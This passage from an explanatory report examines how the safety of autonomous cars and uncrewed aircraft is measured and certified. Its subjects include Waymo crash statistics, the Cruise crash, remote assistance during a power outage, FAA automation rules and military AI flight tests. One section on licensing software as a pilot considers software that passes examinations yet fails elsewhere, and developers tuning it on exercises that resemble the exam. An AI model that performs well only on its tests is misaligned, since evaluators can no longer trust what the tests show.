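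The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked Waymo's claim with a different method. Teoh and colleagues collected 1,692 federal crash records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, of which 736 were usable crashes. They read each crash description to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported a similar crash to the police, and classed 22 per cent as reportable or possibly reportable. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police-reported human crashes in the same areas and years.

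Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. The study is a preprint that has not completed peer review, and it relies on the researchers' judgement and on descriptions that the companies wrote. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* gives the distances as 50 million miles for Waymo and 222 billion for human drivers, and notes that Austin was an exception to the overall result.

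Estimates of Waymo's safety in San Francisco depend heavily on the comparison used. According to Streetsblog USA (2026), the IIHS researchers found 35 per cent fewer crashes there, compared with 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix. Waymo claims on its website that it has 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the busy streets where its cars spend their time, while the IIHS researchers used an average for the whole urban area. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people report may also have affected the lower figure.

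The reductions also vary by type of crash. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They would have had 169 rear-end collisions causing injury, but had 88. Rear-end collisions therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, whereas at human rates they would make up about a sixth. A car that brakes cautiously cannot always prevent the driver behind from hitting it.

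### Outcomes too rare to judge

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, and a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 5 per cent chance of recording none. Waymo's serious-injury category, which includes deaths, is more informative because it has more events, but it contains only three Waymo crashes. If Waymo cannot obtain the police report on a crash by the publication date, it lists the severity as unknown, so later reports could raise the count.

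Results for individual cities can look much stronger than they are. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars drove 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, but by chance would have had none about 15 per cent of the time. Across all its cities, Waymo's cars had 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13. Waymo does not mark that difference as statistically significant.

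Averages also provide little information about unusual situations. In 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo's cars have had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than expected, but that figure combines all streets. It could hide a weakness near schools if only a small share of the miles were driven there.

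### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her as well, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and triggered a maneuver to pull over out of traffic, which moved the car forward about 20 feet with the pedestrian trapped underneath. Teoh and colleagues say this probably added to her injuries.

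The first impact was hard to foresee and left little time to react. The second mistake happened after the car had stopped, when waiting would have had almost no downside. Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions because a stationary car can cause another crash. It becomes dangerous if someone is under the car, but the software had no reliable estimate of where the pedestrian had gone.

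Testing each action separately could have missed the problem. Engineers could show that the car braked for pedestrians, stopped after a collision and pulled safely to the side, without testing the three in that order with a person under the car. The correct response depended on what had happened several seconds earlier. A human driver who had just seen a person disappear in front of the car would probably have got out to look before moving it, without needing a rule for that sequence.

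Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. The faulty decision had injured one person, but every car with the same software could have made it. Teoh and colleagues say the Uber and Cruise crashes reduced public confidence and led to the closure of both companies' driverless programmes.

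### Reporting and oversight

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) require developers of autonomous cars to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads. Since 2014, California has required companies testing these cars to report any crash that causes injury or damage. NHTSA has required crash reports nationally since 2021, mainly to help it find defects and order recalls.

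NHTSA originally asked for reports of any incident involving physical contact. In June 2025 it raised the reporting threshold closer to the one at which human drivers must report a crash to the police. This should make future comparisons with human drivers easier, but it removes minor incidents from the data that might be an early sign of a fault.

Federal rules still do not require companies to report how far their driverless cars travel. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or none, so researchers cannot calculate comparable crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the proportions of different crash types, which does not require mileage but cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says the federal monitoring system needs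 improvement. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

The federal records also put people who steer a car remotely in the same category as people who only advise it. A researcher therefore cannot tell from that entry how much of the driving the software did.

### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars can request a remote worker's help in interpreting an unusual scene while continuing to drive themselves. The company says an independent audit found that this *remote assistance* followed good industry practice. Remote assistance can replace some of a driver's judgement, but only if the car detects that it needs help and can wait for an answer. At Tempe, the impact came only 5.6 seconds after detection, and the software did not recognise the emergency for most of that time.

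Remote workers also cost less than drivers because one person can help many cars, as long as the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars needed help at once.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A surge in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service,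 told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes a worker one minute to answer. On average 17 workers are busy, and a team of 30 will almost always be enough. During a power cut, each moving car sends six requests an hour, or 100 a minute for the whole fleet. The team can answer only 30 a minute, so the queue grows until 700 cars are waiting and the 300 still moving send only 30 requests a minute. Each car then waits about 23 minutes at a junction.

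Adding staff would help, but a company that hired enough for the worst hour would pay most of them to do nothing on ordinary days. Some of the stopped Waymo cars were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may therefore have needed to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

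Waymo's explanation is plausible, but the company did not give the figures needed to check it: how many cars stopped, how many requests they made, how long they waited and how many people were answering. The 7,000 successful crossings show that the software could often handle a dark signal, but there is no count of unsuccessful crossings to compare them with. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog and did not mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much the network disruption contributed.

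Sparrow and colleagues warned that machines with the same design and training could fail together. That warning applies here, although they were mainly concerned about machines making the same mistake. Waymo's cars made the same cautious choice, which was reasonable for any one car, but together they overwhelmed the people they depended on. Human drivers also struggled at the dark junctions, and police had to direct traffic at some of them, but those drivers did not all have to wait for answers from the same small group.

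Crash statistics are a poor measure of this risk because they don't count a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anyone. Axios pointed out that hundreds of stopped cars could obstruct emergency vehicles after an earthquake or during a fire. The statistics also treat miles as largely independent trials, but a thousand cars affected by the same power cut are closer to one trial of a citywide emergency than to a thousand. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary conditions but have been through very few citywide emergencies.

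After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars should then send fewer questions to remote workers, which should reduce the backlog. The change also removes a human check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Whether that is safe depends on how often the workers' answers had prevented a mistake, and Waymo has not published that figure. If the workers had approved every request, the check only caused delay, but if they had corrected one in a hundred, the software now has to get those cases right without them.

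## Civil aircraft with no pilot aboard

Unlike Waymo, a civil aircraft maker needs a regulator to approve the aircraft's design. The approval rules are mostly based on having a pilot in the cockpit, so removing the pilot leaves duties with nobody to perform them. An applicant can design the aircraft to perform each duty, assign it to a person on the ground, or restrict flights so that the duty does not arise.

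### How the rules divide the work

American civil aviation has three main sets of rules. Airworthiness rules cover the aircraft's design, licensing rules cover the pilot's knowledge and skill, and operating rules cover how and where the pilot may fly the aircraft. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) describes the manufacturer as responsible for designing systems that perform their intended functions, and the pilot as responsible for conducting each flight safely with those systems in the conditions that actually occur.

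The FAA cannot regulate the weather or the terrain, so it limits where and when an aircraft may fly. It acknowledges that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside those limits and that the pilot must then manage with whatever is available. This duty covers every state that the designers and the limits left out. Nobody has written the duty out as a list, so an applicant cannot simply copy it into a software specification.

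The FAA asks applicants to describe automation task by task, because it considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term for setting requirements. It sorts tasks into four categories:

| Category | What performs the task | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | The pilot, with help from the automation | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | The automation | Yes | Yes |
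| Alternative | The automation, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | The automation | No | No |

One aircraft may have tasks in all four categories. A pilot on the ground can still supervise some of them, so removing the pilot from the aircraft does not make every task autonomous.

For an autonomous task, the automation must "reliably identify and execute appropriate behaviors for all possible operational conditions", because nobody can intervene. Engineers might meet that standard for raising the flaps at a set speed, where they can list the conditions, but a task such as choosing somewhere to land has far too many conditions to test. The FAA suggests breaking large tasks such as navigation into smaller ones, which also helps testers separate the parts they can check thoroughly from the parts they cannot.

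The framework contains principles but no instructions for getting a particular aircraft approved. One of the unsolved problems the FAA lists is how to write requirements for tasks that people have always done, such as seeing and avoiding other aircraft.

### Rules that mention a pilot

Smaller American aeroplanes must meet airworthiness rules called Part 23. *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* (Cook, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that uncrewed aircraft can meet these rules as they stand. The standards body ASTM published the paper, whose contributors include employees of Reliable Robotics and Wisk. Both companies are developing such aircraft, so they have a commercial interest in avoiding new rules.

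The paper's method is to look for the *safety intent* of each rule, the hazard it was written to prevent. Its percentages correspond to 32 rules that mention or imply a pilot on board. Thirteen of these concern information and controls, seven concern aerodynamics, and the rest concern structure, system design, emergencies on board, and whether the aircraft performs accurately and repeatably.

Some of these rules are easy to convert. A requirement for a fire extinguisher within the pilot's reach becomes a requirement for an automatic system that detects and suppresses fires, which engineers can test on the ground. Converting other rules requires much more evidence. Part 23 requires an aircraft to be controllable without exceptional piloting skill, which a test pilot traditionally judges by flying set manoeuvres. For an uncrewed aircraft, Cook and colleagues expect a systematic demonstration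 across the approved conditions, often with extensive simulation as well as flight tests.

Removing the pilot can also make a failure more serious. In one example, a failure counts as minor because the pilot can deal with it, and the design may allow it once in 1,000 hours. Without the pilot, the same failure could be catastrophic, and the limit becomes once in 10 million hours (for airliners, once in a billion). By the rule of three, the failure-free testing needed to show compliance rises from 3,000 hours to 30 million, or about 3,400 years for one aircraft flying day and night.

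Some have suggested making every safety target ten times stricter to compensate for the missing pilot. Cook and colleagues reject this because the existing process already tightens the targets where the pilot mattered and leaves the others alone. Their reasoning is sound for failures that engineers have identified. It also shows that, as with MCAS, the old classification could depend on pilots mishandling no more than one in 10,000 of the failures they were expected to handle. Regulators never measured whether pilots met that standard, so an uncrewed aircraft may have to demonstrate a level of safety that crewed aircraft were only assumed to have.

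Failure rates are also an awkward measure for software. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a task force paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, points out that a finished neural network will probably give the same response to the same state, so its failure rate depends on which states it encounters. The task force thinks engineers probably need another measure of risk, but does not propose one.

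### Finding a place to land

With no pilot aboard, someone or something else must take over the pilot's duties, such as handling an engine failure. Suppose a single-engine cargo aircraft loses power 1,500 metres above the ground. It glides at 45 metres a second and travels ten metres forward for each metre it descends. In still air it can reach any point within 15 kilometres, an area of about 700 square kilometres, and it has five and a half minutes before it touches down. A wind of 15 metres a second moves that area five kilometres downwind, so the aircraft can glide 20 kilometres with the wind but only ten against it.

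American operating rules require pilots to fly high enough to make an emergency landing without undue hazard to people below. The rules don't specify how to choose the landing site. Pilots learn to look for long, flat, open ground and to land into the wind. They infer from a row of poles that there are wires, and they may choose another field if they see cattle. An instructor checks this skill by reducing the power during a training flight and watching what the student does.

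If software takes over, engineers have to state each part of the skill as a requirement. The software must recognise the loss of power within a set time and calculate which sites are within reach, allowing for wind and the height lost in turns. It must reject sites that are too short, too steep, obstructed or occupied, and keep checking its choice on the way down. If no site passes, it must pick the least harmful one, because a gliding aircraft has to land somewhere. Costello's landing specification for a helicopter did not need this requirement, because the helicopter could abandon an approach and return to a set point.

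The tests then have to vary the conditions. Five heights, eight wind directions, four wind speeds, three loads, four kinds of light, four states of the ground, three degrees of power loss and a radio link that either works or does not make

5 × 8 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 46,080

combinations over a single stretch of country. A route with 1,000 distinct stretches has about 46 million. A simulator could run them all, but the results would be only as good as its images of ploughed, flooded and freshly sown fields.

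Giving the choice to a remote pilot avoids some of this testing, if there is time. The aircraft descends at 4.5 metres a second, so an engine failure at 150 metres, just after take-off, leaves 33 seconds. In that time the remote pilot would have to notice the failure, study the video, choose a site and send a command. An uncrewed aircraft with a working engine might circle until a lost radio link returns, but this aircraft cannot.

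A remote pilot also needs equipment that regulators can trust. Cook and colleagues say that anyone with duties in the flight must have enough information and control over the aircraft to perform those duties, wherever that person sits. The evidence for certification may therefore extend to the ground station. They cite a 2023 opinion in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the principle of tailoring oversight of this equipment.

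The third option is to restrict the route. If the operator flies only where a surveyed landing strip is always within gliding range, the software can choose from a short list of strips instead of judging unfamiliar fields. It still has to find out whether a strip is blocked by snow or a parked lorry. Soon after take-off the aircraft can glide only to ground nearly straight ahead, so the operator also needs runways with clear land beyond them. These limits make testing manageable but rule out many places where customers might want cargo delivered.

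### Missing duties and operating limits

A list of duties may be incomplete even if the applicant converts every duty on it. Cook and colleagues identify showing that the list is complete as a specific difficulty, because the surroundings can vary in so many combinations. The industry has agreed methods for analysing combinations of conditions in conventional safety assessments, but it has no guidelines for combinations in the operating environment. Cook and colleagues still conclude that the existing rules are adequate, partly because the FAA reviews the operation separately from the aircraft. The second review gives the FAA another chance to notice a missing duty, but it does not provide a method for finding one.

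Operating limits can greatly reduce the number of combinations. The delivery flight with twenty factors at four levels each had 1.1 trillion combinations. If the operator holds ten of those factors at a single level, for example by flying only in daylight, in calm air and with a standard load, 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 remain. The AIAA task force recommends using such limits in place of some of the design rigour, arguing that software with less supporting evidence can still be safe to operate within carefully defined boundaries.

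Limits work best on factors that the operator can measure before take-off and that change slowly. The weather, for example, may change during the flight. Operators also cannot deliberately hold a factor constant unless they know that it matters. Limiting where the aircraft flies helps even with unknown factors, because a crash in an empty desert is less likely to hurt anyone. The AIAA task force also wants certification to focus on managing risk instead of "proving safety". One of its two leaders contributed to the ASTM paper, so the two groups' support for flexible evidence is not fully independent.

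The FAA advises designers and operators to monitor aircraft in service for unforeseen conditions, which should fill gaps in the list of duties over time. On a crewed aircraft, the first pilot to meet such a condition has a chance to deal with it, but an aircraft without a pilot may have no suitable response until engineers have studied the event and changed the software.

### Reliable Robotics and the Cessna Caravan

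Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is fitting an automatic flight system to the Cessna 208 Caravan, a small single-engine cargo aircraft. The autopilot is meant to stay engaged through taxiing, take-off, cruise, landing and braking. The company announced in August 2022 that the FAA had accepted the system's certification basis, the set of rules it must satisfy. At this stage, a pilot remains aboard to handle abnormal procedures.

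These choices greatly reduce what the software has to decide. The Caravan is already certified, and Cook and colleagues note that a converted aircraft can draw on its earlier compliance with Part 23 and on flight tests with a pilot aboard, so the company can concentrate on the new equipment and how it works with the old controls. The remote pilot keeps the open-ended decisions, presumably including where to land if the engine fails. Under the FAA's categories, flying the aircraft would be a supervised or alternative task, depending on whether the remote pilot has to monitor the system.

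The agreement follows the usual order of a certification project. The *certification basis* sets the required outcome, the *means of compliance* set specific criteria for achieving it, and the *methods of compliance* are the tests and analyses that show the aircraft meets those criteria. For example, the basis might require protection from fire, the means might specify how soon a detector must respond, and the method might be a ground test with real smoke.

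Aviation Week's *FAA OKs Reliable Robotics’ Certification Basis For Autoflight* reports that Reliable Robotics and the FAA recorded the certification basis in a G-1 issue paper. The basis applies Part 23 and is for a *supplemental type certificate*, which approves a change to an existing design. A set of G-2 papers defines how the company must show compliance. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Makes Progress On FAA Means Of Compliance* reports that these papers later advanced from the second stage of review to the third. The FAA has also approved the overall project plan, according to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA*.

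These documents settle what the company must show and how, but none of them is a certificate, and the company must then produce the evidence. In May 2025, Cook and colleagues, including two Reliable Robotics employees, still described the first applications for highly automated uncrewed aircraft as projects from which others would learn.

By August 2026 Congress was considering a bill to speed up certification of new kinds of aircraft, including electric models that take off vertically. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) say in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* that the bill has bipartisan support and would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. A faster process could let applicants know sooner what to test, but it would not reduce the number of conditions that matter.

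Keeping a pilot aboard lets the company gather experience, as safety drivers did for Waymo, but it has a similar weakness. The FAA warns that pilots who routinely use automation may lose the skills they need when it is unavailable. A Caravan pilot whose autopilot handles every normal flight would get little practice flying by hand, but would have to take over in the most difficult situations. Certifying this arrangement would also postpone the certification of automation for the hardest duties until the company applies to remove the pilot.

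### Licensing software as a pilot

An authority could try to avoid listing every duty by examining the software as it examines a pilot. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) at the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed a version of this in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. They compare licensing such a system to issuing a driving licence, which allows a person to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes. The licensing authority needs enough evidence to justify the permission it is granting, not proof that the driver will never make a mistake.

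One proposal describes a small aircraft that plans its own reconnaissance flights and has trouble with strong winds near trees and buildings. Its first licence might cover light winds over flat ground. Later licences could add either stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and a final one could cover general use. The aircraft would do useful work at each stage, and its record would provide evidence for the next licence.

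The examiner needs a standard for judging the software's behaviour, which Tate and colleagues call a *normative oracle*. It consists of an answer key, a way of comparing the behaviour with the key, and a score. Judging a result is often easier than making the decision that led to it. Choosing a path through rough ground is hard, but it is easy to see when a vehicle has got stuck. An examiner of emergency landings could mark a collision with power lines as a failure without knowing which field was the best place to land.

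As with naval pilots, examiners can learn more from a short test of a person than from the same test of software. As an invented example, suppose that 80 per cent of candidates are sound pilots who handle 99.9 per cent of exercises correctly, and 20 per cent are weak ones who handle 70 per cent correctly. A weak candidate has only a 3 per cent chance of getting ten exercises right in a row, so an examiner can be about 99 per cent sure that a candidate who does this is sound.

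The calculation assumes that anyone who does well in the exercises will also cope outside them. Software, however, could perform perfectly in the exercises and badly elsewhere. Suppose the examiner initially gives this a 20 per cent chance, with 60 per cent for sound software and 20 per cent for weak software. After ten correct exercises, the chance that the software is good only at the test rises to 25 per cent, because weak software would probably have made a mistake by then and software of this kind would not. More exercises of the same sort would not lower that chance.

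The possibility is realistic. The Department of Defense warns that it is unknown how opaque software and artificial intelligence components will perform in untested scenarios. Developers may also train or adjust software on exercises that resemble the examination.

In addition to a short flight test, the licence proposed by Tate and colleagues would draw on how the developers built the software, mathematical proofs, its record in similar conditions and monitoring in flight. They want examiners to see the software respond appropriately and consistently to unforeseen situations, and to use instruments that show what is happening inside it. Examiners can also do things with software that they can't do with people, such as running thousands of copies through different exercises at once and repeating the whole examination after every change.

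These measures would make the third possibility less likely, but each has limits. People still design the exercises around what they think might vary. A licence for light winds over flat ground does not protect against a failure caused by a certain angle of sunlight. An appendix in a companion volume by Tate and colleagues describes formal methods as the only robust way to verify future autonomous decisions, but accepts that some state spaces are too big to analyse in a reasonable time.

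Changing the software would be expensive under this scheme. Tate and colleagues point out that developers would have to license it again after each change, because the change might invalidate earlier evidence. Software that keeps learning would need repeated examinations, and might have its licence narrowed or be reset to an earlier version. They concluded in 2016 that existing methods were not good enough to support the use of autonomous systems that learn.

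The FAA's framework reserves qualifications for people, so it does not treat software as a candidate for a pilot's licence, and it makes the applicant responsible for a safe design. It advises against describing automation as though it were a person, even with terms such as "teaming" and "assistant", because they can mislead people about what a system can do. An authority could still use Tate and colleagues' stepwise permissions and independent marking without calling the result a licence.

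### Rating a pilot's interventions

Test pilots could supply some of the evidence by recording when they had to step in. Joslin, a former FAA and military test pilot, proposed a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). Existing scales, such as Cooper-Harper for handling, rate the pilot and aircraft together, so a skilful pilot can make up for a poor aircraft. Joslin wants to rate how much pilot intervention the automation needed.

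The scale has six ratings, and pilots give one only when they intervene. The rating is 1 or 2 in a normal situation, 3 or 4 in an abnormal one, and 5 or 6 in an emergency. The lower number in each pair means that an existing procedure was enough, and the higher one means that the pilot had to adapt or invent a procedure.

The scale would separate two kinds of intervention on Aurora's helicopter. Landing by hand at the spot marked with sandbags would probably rate 1 or 2, because the pilot avoided only an inconvenience. Taking control to keep the helicopter from flying into trees would rate 5 or 6. Requiring pilots to rate every intervention would have filled the gap in that day's landing record.

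Engineers could program the software to handle an emergency rated 5, because a written procedure already exists. In an emergency rated 6, the pilot had to invent a response because no procedure covered the situation, and this is the part of the job that is hardest to turn into a requirement.

Joslin based the scale on the Turing test, which a computer passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. He wants evaluators to judge whether the automation is at least as safe as a human pilot, even in unforeseeable situations. But testers cannot plan tests for situations they have not foreseen, and a series of uneventful flights may mean only that no such situation arose.

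The ratings also depend on the pilot's judgement. Joslin recognises that some interventions will be unnecessary or wrong, and wants reviewers to check each one. They would have to work out what the automation would have done without the intervention, as Waymo's engineers do after a safety driver takes over. A simulator can help, but only if it reproduces the conditions that worried the pilot. Missed interventions are harder to find, because a pilot who fails to notice a danger does not record it unless something goes wrong.

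The scale could be just as useful on aircraft that keep their pilots. *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk published by the Society of Experimental Test Pilots, presents it as a way to identify and categorise what pilots contribute to aviation safety. If airlines collected these ratings along with the hours flown, regulators could estimate how often crews rescue their aircraft and how often they have to improvise, neither of which can be learned from accident reports. An applicant who wanted to remove the pilot would then have to account for the measured number of rescues.

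## Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed combat jets that carry missiles and fly beside crewed fighters. In 2022 and 2023 it tested machine-learning software in a modified F-16, with safety pilots in the cockpit who could take over. In 2026 it ordered two uncrewed designs into production. Without safety pilots, testers lost their last fallback in the air, but a failed test could destroy an aircraft without killing a pilot.

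### Machine learning in a modified F-16

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than two decades to evaluate flight control software. In 2022 engineers gave it enough computing power to run *agents*, which are learned programs that choose the aircraft's manoeuvres.

One set of agents came from a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) effort to build software that could dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these agents taught themselves in "billions" of simulations. They had already beaten human pilots in simulation, but Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that nothing in those simulations stopped them from exceeding the F-16's structural limits. The developers added rules to prevent this shortly before the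 live flights. Without those rules, an agent could have kept winning simulated fights with manoeuvres that would damage a real aircraft.

Between 1 and 16 December 2022, agents from two programmes flew the X-62A on 12 flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that its agents fought simulated opponents at long range, while DARPA's fought them at close range. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes, and could change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

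In September 2023 the agents dogfought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to nose-to-nose attacks. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

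Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 4,800 lines a flight. Overt Defense says all 21 flights came before the dogfights, so the true total may be higher. Either way, the team changed the software quickly, whereas the managers of Deep Space 1 had refused to send Remote Agent a correction for a known fault because its team had not tested the correction enough.

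### What the safety pilots allowed testers to leave unproved

The X-62A team could make changes so quickly because the aircraft's safety did not depend on the agents being right. Engineers had proved its system of *safety trips* in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed the agents. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot, who can also disconnect the software at any time.

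Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that each test carried no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight. The testers also left plenty of room for recovery. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet among the criteria for breaking off a fight. The desert at Edwards is about 700 metres above sea level, so even if the testers measured from sea level, the aircraft had at least 2,300 metres below it. In the simplified calculation for Auto GCAS, an aircraft descending at 150 metres a second needed 456 metres to recover.

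Testers therefore had to show that the trips would disconnect a misbehaving agent in time and that a pilot could then recover. They did not have to show that the agent would choose well in every fight or could deal with an engine failure. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explicitly makes similar exclusions for a planned test of a neural network flying as a wingman. It covers only the time between a human pilot's arrival at the test range and departure from it. The team would plan and simulate every scenario before flying it, and a safety pilot would be the last line of defence. The analysis describes this as a subset of what an operational aircraft would need.

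Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the agents during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the other flights or how often the automatic trips acted. Even if no pilot had intervened on any of the 21 flights, the rule of three would only put the rate of needed interventions below about one flight in seven. The software also changed so much between flights that the flights were hardly repeated trials of the same system.

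The trips were also designed to hand the aircraft to a person. An uncrewed aircraft instead needs a backup that can stabilise it, keep it flying and decide where it goes next. Researchers have used the X-62A to test one possible part of such a backup, a form of run-time assurance that blends safe commands into the pilot's own as the aircraft nears a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits.

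The X-62A's early flights left out much of what makes combat unpredictable. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that they did not include real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force partly addressed the lack of real sensors in April 2026. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports 27 interceptions on eight flights, in which an agent used a live infrared sensor to steer towards a T-38 jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* says the Air Force is adding a new radar and will resume more elaborate tests in early 2027.

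### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jets with no safety pilot. They extend the sensors and weapons of a crewed fighter and take on some of the risk its pilot would otherwise face. AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* reports that General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October, six months after it began ground tests.

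The first CCAs can taxi, take off, patrol along set waypoints, return to base and land by themselves, according to The Aviationist (2026). These are well-defined tasks, closer to automation than autonomy, so testers can write down much of what the aircraft should do. Firing a missile takes more care. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes how testers built up to it with the YFQ-44A in 2026:

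| Stage | What testers examined | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with an inert missile attached | How the aircraft handles with the load | Firing commands |
| Simulated firing | Whether the aircraft carries out the operator's commands exactly | Release of the missile |
| Live firing of an inert missile | Whether the real release matches the digital models | A real target |

Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) confirms that the target existed only in software. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A went through a similar sequence and fired its first missile from an internal weapons bay. These tests show that both aircraft can release a missile on command, but they provide little evidence about how well either would find or identify an enemy.

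The Air Force says it does not need the aircraft to make the final decision to release a weapon. A human operator commands each CCA at all times, and only the operator can make that decision. The operator may be flying another aircraft, and Rogoway's publication has reported that an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit. The human is "in the loop" for firing, because it requires their decision, and "on the loop" for most of the flying, which they only supervise.

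### A crash during take-off tests

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company airport in the Californian desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and after a joint review with the Air Force, YFQ-42A flights had resumed by 21 May.

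An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity to calculate how strongly it will respond to its controls. If the centre of gravity is further back than calculated, the same movement of the tail will raise the nose too far. A pilot aboard might have felt the difference and corrected it, though there would have been little time so close to the ground. The cause was also much more ordinary than the hidden interactions that testers of autonomy worry about, because engineers have calculated weight and balance since the earliest days of aviation.

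Less than four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to flight, the Air Force ordered both designs into production, four months ahead of schedule. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the Air Force expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. A production contract does not certify that an aircraft is safe for every planned use. Neither design had fired a missile when the Air Force placed the orders.

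### Separating the aircraft from its mission software

The Air Force is buying the CCAs' *mission autonomy*, the software that carries out combat tasks, separately from the aircraft. Six companies can compete to supply it, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. All six must work with a set of government-owned technical standards, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which is meant to let the Air Force move software from one aircraft to another. In February 2026 the Air Force said it had used this architecture to integrate mission software on both prototypes.

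This flexibility could require a great deal of testing. Two aircraft and six suppliers make 12 pairings. If each supplier released four versions a year, there would be 48 new pairings to test annually, before counting the different missions.

Code isolation would reduce testing if the mission software could only request a heading, speed or height from separate flight software. Testers would still have to check whether each new mission program does its job, but they would not have to retest the flight software each time.

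A common architecture does not by itself provide this isolation. It can specify how two programs exchange messages and still let a fault in one affect the other, for instance by using up computing time they share. Isolation would not have prevented the April crash, because the mistake was in the autopilot.

### Testing in repeated rounds

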